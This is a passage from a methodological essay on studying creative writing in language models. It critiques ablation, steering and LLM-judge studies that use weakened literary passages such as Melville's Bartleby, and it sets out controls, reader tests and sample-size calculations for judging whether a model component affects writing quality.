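The rewriting mostly removes danger and conflict, but a story about an uneventful delivery could still be better written than one about a crash. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of creativity is heavily tied to creative writing and its common subjects.

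Steering may also have made the model more likely to tell a story at all. One prompt describes survivors who follow the advice of a Magic Eight Ball. Without steering, the output contains a discussion of the premise and a question about what the user thinks it means. With steering, the output is a scene in which the group's leader questions the ball. A reader may prefer the second text because it tells a story.

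This method studies the model that writes, but it explains only how that model's activations differ between two kinds of prompt. To isolate creativity, the prompts would have to call for the same events and differ only in how inventively they ask the model to tell them.

### Keeping readers' disagreements

Researchers often remove disagreement before analysing the ratings. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that WritingPreferenceBench used 11 evaluators with eight hours of training, and kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. *RAVEL* averages two raters' scores and says this preserves the diversity of human judgement, but an average of 4 could come from two scores of 4 or from a 1 and a 7.

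Averaging can hide a large effect. Suppose that ablating a component turns a model's ornate prose into plain prose, and that 20 readers rate both versions from 1 to 7. Ten of them like plain prose and ten like ornate prose:

| Readers | Ornate version | Plain version | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten who like plain prose | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Ten who like ornate prose | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Average of all 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

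A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the component has no effect on quality, even though every reader scored the two versions four points apart. The average also depends on which readers are recruited. If 14 of the 20 readers liked plain prose, the average effect would be +1.6, and the researcher would report that ablation improves the writing.

Researchers can't tell from agreement figures alone whether readers have opposite tastes or are choosing carelessly. Two readers picked at random from the original panel would prefer the same version only 47% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need each reader to judge many pairs, so that they can check whether the reader's choices are consistent.

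Marco and colleagues trained a model for each of the 101 readers in their five datasets, which contain 1,471 stories. Each model used 17 measured properties of the stories, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in sentiment, to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. They then grouped the readers by which properties mattered most. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of expression and changes in emotion.

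This supports treating lay readers and critics separately, but it doesn't establish that expertise causes the difference. The two groups' ratings came from different datasets and covered different stories. If the stories in one dataset vary more in readability, readability will tend to matter more in models of that dataset's ratings. A fairer test would have both groups rate the same stories, as the study of imitated authors did.

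Averaging still has its uses. It reduces random error, and many readers rate too few texts for a reliable model of their individual taste. A statistical model can combine the two approaches if researchers keep every score:

rating = baseline + reader's leniency + (average effect + reader's own effect) × ablation

where *ablation* is 1 for the ablated version and 0 otherwise. Saakyan and colleagues included a leniency term, which allows for readers who call more expressions creative than others do. Leniency alone wouldn't help in the example, because both groups give the same average score. The reader's own effect is the term that separates them, at +4 for one group and −4 for the other.

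The same choice affects a probe. If the 20 readers rate a hundred stories that vary only in how ornate they are, the averages will all be close to 4, and a probe trained on them will have almost no variation to predict. Probes trained on each group's ratings separately could both succeed, but with opposite directions.

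## Weakened versions of literary passages as comparisons

Because two separately written stories make a poor contrast pair, researchers can make the worse text themselves by taking an admired passage and damaging one property, such as its imagery, while leaving everything else unchanged. They then look for model components that respond differently to the two versions. The stories about Mary the vegetarian apply this idea to coherence, and Zou and Xu applied it to quality in general. However, very few edits damage only one property.

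### One sentence, weakened four ways

The narrator of Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853) is a lawyer who remembers the day his new copyist arrived:

*I can see that figure now—pallidly neat, pitiably respectable, incurably forlorn!*

| Property | Weakened version | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | I can see that figure now—neat in a pallid way, pitiably respectable, and forlorn beyond cure! | The sentence is five words longer and has two fewer adverbs |
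| Imagery | I can see that figure now—perfectly neat, pitiably respectable, incurably forlorn! | "Perfectly" is a much more common word, and it sounds like praise |
| Voice | The figure was pallidly neat, pitiably respectable and incurably forlorn. | The narrator and his act of remembering disappear, and the tense changes |
| Structure | I can see that figure now. It was pallidly neat. It was pitiably respectable. It was incurably forlorn! | The rhythm changes too, and "it was" occurs three times |

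The imagery edit is the best controlled, because "perfectly" has the same number of syllables and the same stress as "pallidly". But a component that responds to this edit may be responding to how common the word is rather than to the imagery.

The structure edit unavoidably changes the rhythm, and it also damages the next sentence, "It was Bartleby." Those three words are abrupt and a little comic after Melville's exclamation, but after three sentences about what "it was", they read like the last item in a list. Researchers therefore need to check the text around an edit as well as the edited words.

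### How two models scored weakened passages

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) weakened five canonical passages by hand, making six versions of each. The passages were by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, scored every version out of ten in five runs, and Alibaba's QwQ scored them once.

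| Edit | What it does | Mean loss, DeepSeek R1 | Mean loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | replaces words with common synonyms | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | removes sensory detail and metaphor | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | breaks sentences into short, uniform ones | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | rewrites the passage in neutral prose | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | simplifies and fragments the sentences | 2.78 | 3.20 |
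| Combined | applies all five | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The study measures the scores that models give as judges. Moëll didn't examine activations or collect ratings from readers, so the table can't show which model components produce the scores or whether people would agree with them.

DeepSeek's five separate losses add up to 8.08 points, but the combined edit lowered the score by only 5.64. Moëll attributes the gap to the bottom of the scale. Fitzgerald's passage, for example, lost 5.4 points to the rhythm edit and 6.2 to the structure edit, a total of 11.6, which is more than a ten-point scale allows. The rhythm and structure edits also both break up sentences, so adding their losses probably counts some of the damage twice. Without the rhythm edit, the sum is 6.09, close to the combined loss.

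The averages depend heavily on individual authors. Fitzgerald's passage accounts for more than half of the total loss from the rhythm edit, while Morrison's lost only 0.2 points. The voice edit lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. The paper reports p-values as low as 0.00000006, but it treats five runs on each of five passages as 25 independent results. Repeated runs on the same passage mainly show how consistent the judge is. If each passage counts once, the smallest p-value the same test can give is 2/2⁵, or about 0.06.

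Moëll concludes that vocabulary matters little to these judges, although DeepSeek's written reasoning often praised precise word choice. One problem with this conclusion is that a vocabulary edit changes a few words, while a voice edit may change nearly all of them.

In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained language models to identify who wrote single sentences from novels, then masked different kinds of common words, such as pronouns and conjunctions. In the two best models, the loss of accuracy depended almost entirely on how many words they masked. Masking all the common words at once lowered accuracy a lot, but masking the same number of words at random lowered it even more. Without the random comparison, the first result would have seemed to support the old idea that common words carry an author's style.

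The published vocabulary edit also changes more than vocabulary. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, it replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and drops a clause about the children.

Some scores may also have stayed high because the model recognised the passages. In a separate benchmark of 30 texts, DeepSeek's reasoning named the author or the work in six cases, including the passages by Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf. A famous opening may still be recognisable after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so the model may still give it a famous book's score. Moëll doubts that recognition explains the result, because the combined edit lowered the scores sharply, but that edit also makes the source harder to recognise. The vocabulary edit of *Beloved* keeps the house number 124, which opens the novel, while the combined edit begins "The house was bad."

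To test for recognition, Moëll wrote new passages in the styles of the five literary authors in the benchmark. The imitations averaged 7.8 points over five runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. Moëll acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate recognition, because the imitations are also worse writing.

### The Bartleby study

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for literary style inside GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters. The study ran Melville's story and about 14,000 words of GPT-4's imitation of it through the model, then averaged each neuron's activation over segments of 512 tokens. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 differed in activation between the two texts at p < 0.05.

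Then, while the model continued three prompts based on the story, Enkhbayar switched off some of the neurons that differed most. Switching off 50 neurons in one layer raised a score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that these neurons respond to literary prose but hinder the model in writing it.

This conclusion depends on the style score, which the paper defines only in its section on limitations, as a combination of short words, sentence length and comma density. It doesn't give the weights. Consider this sentence:

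*I can see him now, and he was neat, and he was sad, and he was pale, and that was all.*

All of its words have four letters or fewer, compared with half of the words in Melville's sentence about the same figure. It is also longer and has more commas per word, so it exceeds Melville's sentence on all three ingredients. The study did not score Melville's text, so it is unknown whether a rise from 0.793 to 0.997 brings the output closer to his prose or takes it further away.

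GPT-4's text also isn't a weakened version of Melville's in this section's sense, because its events, vocabulary and period are different. GPT-2 may also have seen the original in training. These factors would explain why 83% of the neurons differ. Because the result includes most of the neurons, it does little to identify which ones are related to style.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict with each other:

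- The text gives the largest effect size (the difference in average activation divided by the standard deviation) as 1.4, in layer 18. A table gives it as 3.12, in layer 21.
- The methods describe a strict correction for multiple tests, with a threshold of about 0.00000001, but the count of 27,122 uses p < 0.05.
- Enkhbayar reports testing the ten most discriminating neurons one at a time, but the one whose removal did the most harm isn't in the table of the top 20.
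- Segments that overlap by 128 tokens, as the paper describes, would divide a story of this length into about 50 parts, not the 156 it reports. That many segments would have to share about three quarters of their text with their neighbours, which would make the p-values far too small.

The second prompt wrongly calls Ginger Nut a copyist. In the story he is a twelve-year-old errand boy. The first prompt is Melville's own opening, and without any intervention the model nearly recites the original. Apart from punctuation and one missing "of", the last 25 words of the printed excerpt are Melville's. An intervention on this output may therefore be disrupting recall, which the comparison of familiar and unfamiliar passages could test. The excerpt also doesn't fit the paper's measurements. About 70% of its words have four letters or fewer, while the paper reports an average of 38% for such outputs.

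When Enkhbayar amplified top-ranked neurons instead of removing them, the output had more short words, longer sentences and more commas. Amplifying the neurons therefore pushed the score in the same direction as removing them, which is hard to explain if the neurons hinder good prose.

The effect of removal was also erratic. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, removing two left it unchanged, and removing five lowered it by 8.0%. The score rose only when ten or more were removed. In a separate test on one to four layers, removal lowered the score every time, by 1.8% to 20.7%. The study used three prompts and random sampling, so changes of this size could easily be noise, and it didn't remove randomly chosen neurons to check.

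A simpler explanation is that the score doesn't measure literary quality and varies a good deal by chance. Enkhbayar accepts that the score may explain some of the paradoxical results. Supporting the more interesting explanation would require showing that readers prefer the altered output in blind comparisons and that random removals don't have the same effect.

### Why reading and writing can differ

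Enkhbayar also argues that components that respond to a kind of prose may not help produce it. The warning is sound, and other work provides better evidence for it.

Even when a transformer only reads a passage, it predicts the next token at every position. Just before "pallidly", the activations reflect the model's prediction, which is probably a more common word. After "pallidly", they also reflect Melville's choice. An average over the whole passage therefore mixes the model's responses to Melville's words with its predictions. A component can respond strongly to rare adverbs without making the model more likely to produce one.

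Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2 models. They gave each SAE feature an input score, for how well the words that activate it match the words its weights promote, and an output score, for how much amplifying it raises the probability of the promoted words. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

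One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Choosing features by their output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* similarly found in its 2026 experiments that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it.

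The position where researchers read the activations also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering directions for behaviours such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or using many emoji, and tested them in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Directions taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour worked 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for directions averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour. Both figures use the best layer and strength for each method.

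Averaging over finished text, as the Bartleby study did, can sometimes work. When Ye and colleagues averaged over the prompt and the answer together, steering worked 42.6% of the time. They suggest that a style has to continue from word to word, so the activations in the middle of a stylised answer also contain preparation for more of that style. When they removed the part of the direction that matched the state before an answer, success fell from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and by smaller or similar amounts in the other two models.

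A study of writing that uses literary passages should therefore measure the model's predictions just before the word that the edit changes. Researchers could give the model the pages before Bartleby's arrival, once with their imagery intact and once with it weakened, and end both versions with "I can see that figure now". If the model favours "pallidly" over "perfectly" more strongly after the vivid pages, patching between the two runs can show which components carry the earlier imagery's influence. Because both prompts end with the same words, researchers can patch at a matching position.

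### A procedure

A study needs several edits of each property, made by different people. If one writer weakens the imagery by deleting colours and another by replacing metaphors, a component that responds to both edits is less likely to be tracking particular words. With 20 passages, four properties and three edits of each, a study needs 240 weakened versions. Three control rewrites per passage bring the total to 300, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. Readers should then check that each edit weakened the intended property and left the others mostly unchanged.

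The control rewrites change as much of the text as the weakened versions do but keep the quality. For Melville's sentence, one set might be:

| Version | Wording | Activity of a component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | pallidly neat | 0.8 |
| Rewrite of equal quality | bloodlessly neat | 0.5 |
| Weakened | passably neat | 0.4 |

The original and the weakened version differ by 0.4 in this invented example, but the original and the equally good rewrite already differ by 0.3. Only the remaining 0.1 can be due to the weaker imagery. This is simply the difference between the two edited versions:

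(original − weakened) − (original − rewrite) = rewrite − weakened

Melville's original cancels out, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the model recognises his exact words. Researchers still need the original so readers can confirm that "bloodlessly" is as good as "pallidly".

"Pallidly", "passably" and "perfectly" all have three syllables with the stress on the first, and "passably" is closer to "pallidly" in rarity than "perfectly" is. Researchers should match the edited versions for length and average word frequency over the whole passage, and discard pairs they can't match.

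For patching, the two versions also need the same number of tokens, and a tokenizer may keep "perfectly" whole but split "pallidly" into pieces. When the counts differ, researchers can choose another replacement word, or patch only at later words that occur in both versions, matching each word with its counterpart. An edit that breaks one sentence into four leaves few such matches, so researchers studying structure should instead compare average activations and then ablate the components that differ.

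Researchers should choose components using some authors and test them on others, since a component chosen from Moëll's results for Woolf and Fitzgerald could easily work for only one of them. Hicke and Mimno kept one novel by each author out of training, and their models did worse on those novels than on unseen sentences from the training books. Splitting a single story into training and test segments would therefore make the results look more general than they are. Old books are also a risk, even in very short extracts, because a model may recognize the author. Without any training on the task, Llama 3 8B named the author of 33% of the sentences, and of 88% of those by Dickens.

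Testing thousands of neurons at once also produces many false positives. With 32,768 neurons and a threshold of 0.05, about 1,638 would pass by chance even if none differed. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that compares groups of neurons with random groups, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

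pₖ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

It then accepts the first *k* results, which keeps the expected share of false positives among them to 5%. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it accepts three.

The procedure assumes that the tests are independent, but neurons in the same network are not. An alternative is to swap the labels "rewrite" and "weakened" at random within each pair, find the largest difference across all neurons, and repeat this thousands of times. A real difference should exceed 95% of these maxima. The labels should be swapped for a whole passage at once, because three edits of the same passage aren't independent either.

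Correcting for multiple tests does not remove every kind of false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper runs a typical analysis on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. An untrained network still turns different words into different activations, so researchers should run the same analysis on a randomised copy of their model and subtract the result.

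Finally, an ablation study also needs to remove random components for comparison. These should come from the same layers as the chosen components, equal them in number and have similar average activity. For the Bartleby study, this would mean removing 99 random sets of 50 neurons, one set at a time, and scoring the output each time. If three of those sets raised the score as much as the chosen neurons did, the p-value would be (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the model generated 250 tokens for each of three prompts, the 99 runs would produce about 74,000 tokens, which should take less than an hour on the kind of GPU that Enkhbayar used.

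## Testing whether a finding about a proxy bears on quality

Suppose a study has run those controls and found that switching off a set of attention heads cuts a model's rhyme rate in couplets from 80% to 40%, while switching off random heads barely changes it. The heads affect rhyme, but to learn whether they also affect how good the verse is, the researchers have to ask readers.

### Four claims of increasing strength

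The table lists four claims that researchers might make about the heads. Each needs evidence that the one above it doesn't provide.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The heads' activity correlates with rhyme | Measurements on existing texts |
| The heads cause rhyme | Changing the heads changes the rhyme rate, and changing comparable heads doesn't |
| The heads change judged quality | Readers in a blind test prefer the poems from one version of the model |
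| The heads explain judged quality | Readers' preference changes because the rhymes do, and the heads account for a stated share of the difference between better and worse poems |

Most of the rhyme experiments support the second claim. Even if rhyme correlated with ratings, they wouldn't support the third, because the correlation bound covers only existing texts, and an ablation may change a poem in ways unrelated to rhyme. The fourth claim is even harder to support. If switching off the heads also shortened the lines, readers might dislike the poems for that reason, and the heads would affect judged quality without rhyme being the cause.

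### Two methods that tied on one proxy

Before recruiting readers, researchers can check whether an effect carries over to other proxies. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why one proxy isn't enough. It compared two ways of making six open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) more creative.

Their own method changed the model's weights. They ran the model on creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and other prompts such as "Be precise", and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its input, summed over all tokens. They then selected the weights that ranked high for the creative prompts but not for the others, and multiplied them by a constant greater than 1. The alternative was activation steering, using a direction computed from high-scoring and low-scoring answers to a word-association test.

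That test asks for ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. The score is the average difference in meaning between the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100. Compared with human scores, the models' average percentile was 94.1 with weight steering and 93.9 with activation steering.

The researchers then tried both methods on two more open-ended tasks, finding unusual uses for an object such as a brick and inventing a game-show challenge. The 720 people who rated the results did not know which answers came from steered models. Weight steering raised ratings of originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations on the first task and 0.40 on the second. Activation steering produced no reliable improvement.

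A researcher who used only the word test would have considered the two methods interchangeable. A second automatic measure, the similarity between a model's answers, could have been even more misleading. On the unusual-uses task, activation steering reduced this similarity by 6.6% and weight steering by only 2.4%, but raters found the answers from weight steering more original.

This doesn't prove that changing weights generalises better than changing activations. The activation direction came from answers to the word test, so it may have captured something specific to listing nouns. An activation direction built from the same prompts as the weight method reached only 87.8 on the word test, and Schapiro and colleagues didn't include it in the study with raters. They also didn't include a baseline that scales an equal number of random weights.

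The weight method also had drawbacks. Raters found the unusual uses less useful, and accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by about 3 percentage points. On the game-show task, where raters scored creativity directly, the average gain was 0.24 standard deviations. The result supports the third claim for short ideas, but none of the tasks asked for a story or a poem.

The evidence about where in the network the method works is weaker. Changing only the later layers, about half of them on average, recovered the full gain on the word test, but nobody has checked whether those layers are enough for the tasks that people rated.

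Researchers studying the rhyme heads should write down in advance which other measures they expect to change. If the heads handle rhyme, switching them off should also reduce rhyming in limericks, but it shouldn't make the model worse at tracking where Anna put the key. Researchers should also set the strength of the intervention before the new tests, as Schapiro and colleagues did when they chose their settings on the word test and kept them for the other tasks.

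### A blind test with readers

The test needs four versions of the model. The numbers in this table are invented. The last column is the model's average surprisal on ordinary prose, which rises when an ablation does general damage.

| Version | Heads switched off | Rhyme rate | Surprisal on prose (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | none | 80% | 3.00 |
| Target | the rhyme heads | 40% | 3.06 |
| Random | the same number, from the same layers | 78% | 3.01 |
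| Fluency | other heads, added until surprisal matches the target version | 77% | 3.06 |

The random version, which should again use many different sets, shows the effect of losing this many heads. The fluency version shows the effect of writing somewhat worse in general while still rhyming.

All four versions get the same sampling settings and the same prompts, which state the genre, and write couplets of about the same length. Researchers should keep every couplet, including those from the target version that still rhyme, because discarding them would exaggerate the effect. Readers then see two couplets from the same prompt in random order and choose the better one.

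If the ablation has no effect on quality, readers should choose the intact version's couplet half the time. To detect a true preference of 60% at 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power, the study needs

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194 pairs

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for that significance level and power.

A preference of 60% may be too much to hope for. Suppose that rhyme is the only thing the ablation changes, and that readers choose the rhymed couplet with probability *p* when only one of the two rhymes. They choose evenly when both rhyme or neither does. Pairs in which only the intact version rhymes are more common, by 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points, than pairs in which only the target version rhymes, so

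preference for the intact version = 0.5 + 0.4 × (*p* − 0.5)

Even if readers always chose the rhymed couplet, the overall preference would be only 70%. An overall preference of 60% requires *p* to be 75%. If *p* is 60%, the overall preference is 54%, and detecting that preference takes about 1,220 pairs.

These numbers assume that every judgement is independent. Judgements that share a prompt or a reader tend to agree, so the study needs more of them. If each pair of couplets has one reader, the required number grows by a factor of about

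1 + (judgements per prompt − 1) × ρₚ + (judgements per reader − 1) × ρᵣ

where ρₚ is the correlation between judgements that share a prompt and ρᵣ the correlation between those that share a reader. With 10 judgements per prompt, 20 per reader, ρₚ = 0.1 and ρᵣ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 0.9 + 0.95 = 2.85, and 194 pairs become about 553. Schapiro and colleagues treated each rater as an independent case, although raters in each group judged couplings of texts from the same small pool, so their significance tests may overstate how well the results would hold for new texts.

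Readers should also compare the target version directly with the fluency version, which takes 194 pairs to tell a 60% preference from a 50% one. Comparing each with the intact version instead would take about 388 pairs per comparison, or 776 in total.

### Interpreting the result

The table shows how often readers might choose the other version's couplet over the target version's.

| Intact over target | Fluency over target | Likely interpretation |
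|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The heads improve judged quality in this genre, and general damage doesn't explain it |
| 60% | 50% | Switching off the heads makes the writing worse in general, and rhyme may not matter |
| 50% | 50% | The heads affect rhyme, with no detectable effect on preference |
| 40% | 40% | Readers like these couplets better with fewer rhymes |

If the rhyme rate falls but readers' overall preference doesn't change, the result still tells us how the model rhymes. Readers may not care about rhyme in these couplets, they may miss the rhymes but welcome the absence of forced endings, or some may like rhyme while others dislike it. Recording each reader's choices separately and asking for reasons can help distinguish these explanations.

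The study may also have been too small. If readers choose the intact version in 52% of 194 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45 to 59%, and *p* would be over 70% at the top of that range. Showing that the preference lies between 45 and 55% takes about 860 independent pairs, even if the true value is exactly 50%.

If readers prefer the intact version, the researchers can test whether rhyme is the reason. An editor could change the last words of some couplets in the target version until 80% of all its couplets rhyme, and change the same number of last words in a second copy without adding rhymes. If the preference for the intact version disappears only against the copy with restored rhymes, the lost rhymes probably caused the preference. Looking only at pairs in which both couplets rhyme is less reliable, because the prompts on which the damaged model still rhymes are probably the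 easy ones.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same data

Even after a successful test with readers, other sets of heads may give the same result. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour without error, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. The explanation was not identifiable in the statistical sense, because more than one explanation fit the evidence.

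Language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do the name task on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. GPT-2 got every answer right using either set with all other connections set to zero. Removing either set reduced accuracy to about 46%, so each also appeared necessary.

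*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a milder interpretation, based on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It argues that circuits with different connections can be functionally interchangeable, so different searches may find different versions of one mechanism.

The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) are harder to reconcile with that view. Mahale searched for the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, then converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers contributed most. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Early layers contributed most according to the most common statement, and late layers according to the next most common. The circuits' behaviour also agreed little more than expected by chance.

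The 73.2% figure depends on the mix of settings, because more than half of the combinations produced no circuit and about half of the rest used the same metric. Statements that named only the layers differed 27.1% of the time when the circuits compared were the same size.

The test with readers is still valid. If people like the couplets less when the heads are off, that result holds even if turning off many other heads would have the same effect. But the researchers can't call their set "the rhyme circuit". They can repeat the search with a penalty for reusing the same heads, run the test on the second set, and report both results.

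### What random comparisons can miss

A component can have a much larger effect than randomly chosen ones without carrying any relevant information. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also had an effect on new questions.

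However, replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

The rhyme heads could be similar. To find out, researchers can replace the heads' outputs with those the same heads produce on a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model switches to that rhyme, as Gemma-3-27B often did in Ma and Rui's experiments, the heads carry information about the rhyme sound. If nothing changes, they may only help the model write verse.

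Mahale's results show why random components have to match the real ones in size. Among circuits of equal size, real ones led to more consistent statements than random ones. Combining all his settings reversed this result, but only because large random circuits touch every part of the model and so always produce the same statement.

Comparing the size of an effect matters as much as comparing its location. The rhyme feature that Jacopin injected into Gemma 2 2B had its largest effect just before the missing word, where it raised its word's probability to 0.48. Ten random features also had their largest effects there, but none raised its own preferred word above 0.000004, so only the size of the effect was specific to rhyme. In a Qwen3 model, a rhyme feature multiplied its word's probability by more than 33,000, but only to 0.009, about four times what the best random feature achieved for its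 own word.

Feature labels need a separate check because small changes of wording can change which features are most active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after such changes in five families of open models. Replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) to between 0.37 and 0.79, averaged over layers. When a model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. Some of this drop reflects the language models' own sensitivity to wording, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word after 21% of the smallest edits. If a feature seems to represent vivid imagery, researchers should therefore check that it is also active when the same image appears in other words.

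*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons that take little compute, such as resetting one block of the network to random weights. Twenty random versions are enough to reach p < 0.05 if the real result exceeds all of them. The paper also warns against measuring one thing and making a claim about another. Random baselines can expose some of these mismatches, but they can't show that a rhyme rate is related to quality.

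### From small models to large ones

Much of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those people use to write fiction. Comparing two small models doesn't show what a large one would do. In Jacopin's tests, steering had a stronger effect in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one, although Hanna and Ameisen found that planning generally increases with model size.

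Researchers can use any model, even a large private one, to test whether readers prefer rhyme, because the test doesn't require access to the model's activations. They can ask the model for rhymed and unrhymed couplets and let people choose between them. But to find which attention heads produce the rhymes, they have to test each open model separately, and their conclusions should name the models they tested.

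### A checklist for reading a published study

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which of the four claims does the title make, and which does the evidence support? | The title mentions creativity, but the study measured only a proxy |
| How did the researchers calculate the score? | The formula is missing, or nonsense would score well |
| Could the model have memorised the texts? | All the passages are famous |
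| What differs between the texts in a contrast pair? | They have different authors, lengths or subjects |
| Did the researchers change the component? | They only trained a probe or reported a correlation |
| Did they compare it with random components? | They used one random set, or sets of a different size |
| Did they try activations from other texts? | They only set activations to zero |
| How large is the effect in absolute terms? | The paper gives only ratios or p-values |
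| How many independent texts, prompts and readers were there? | Repeated runs on one passage count as separate cases |
| Does the effect carry over to another proxy, author or genre? | The researchers chose and tested the component on the same texts |
| Did people judge the writing blind? | A language model was the only judge |
| Did the study control for a general loss of fluency? | Any damage to the model could explain the result |
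| Did the researchers look for other components with the same effect? | The paper calls its set "the" mechanism after one search |
| Which models does the conclusion cover? | It refers to language models in general after testing one small model |
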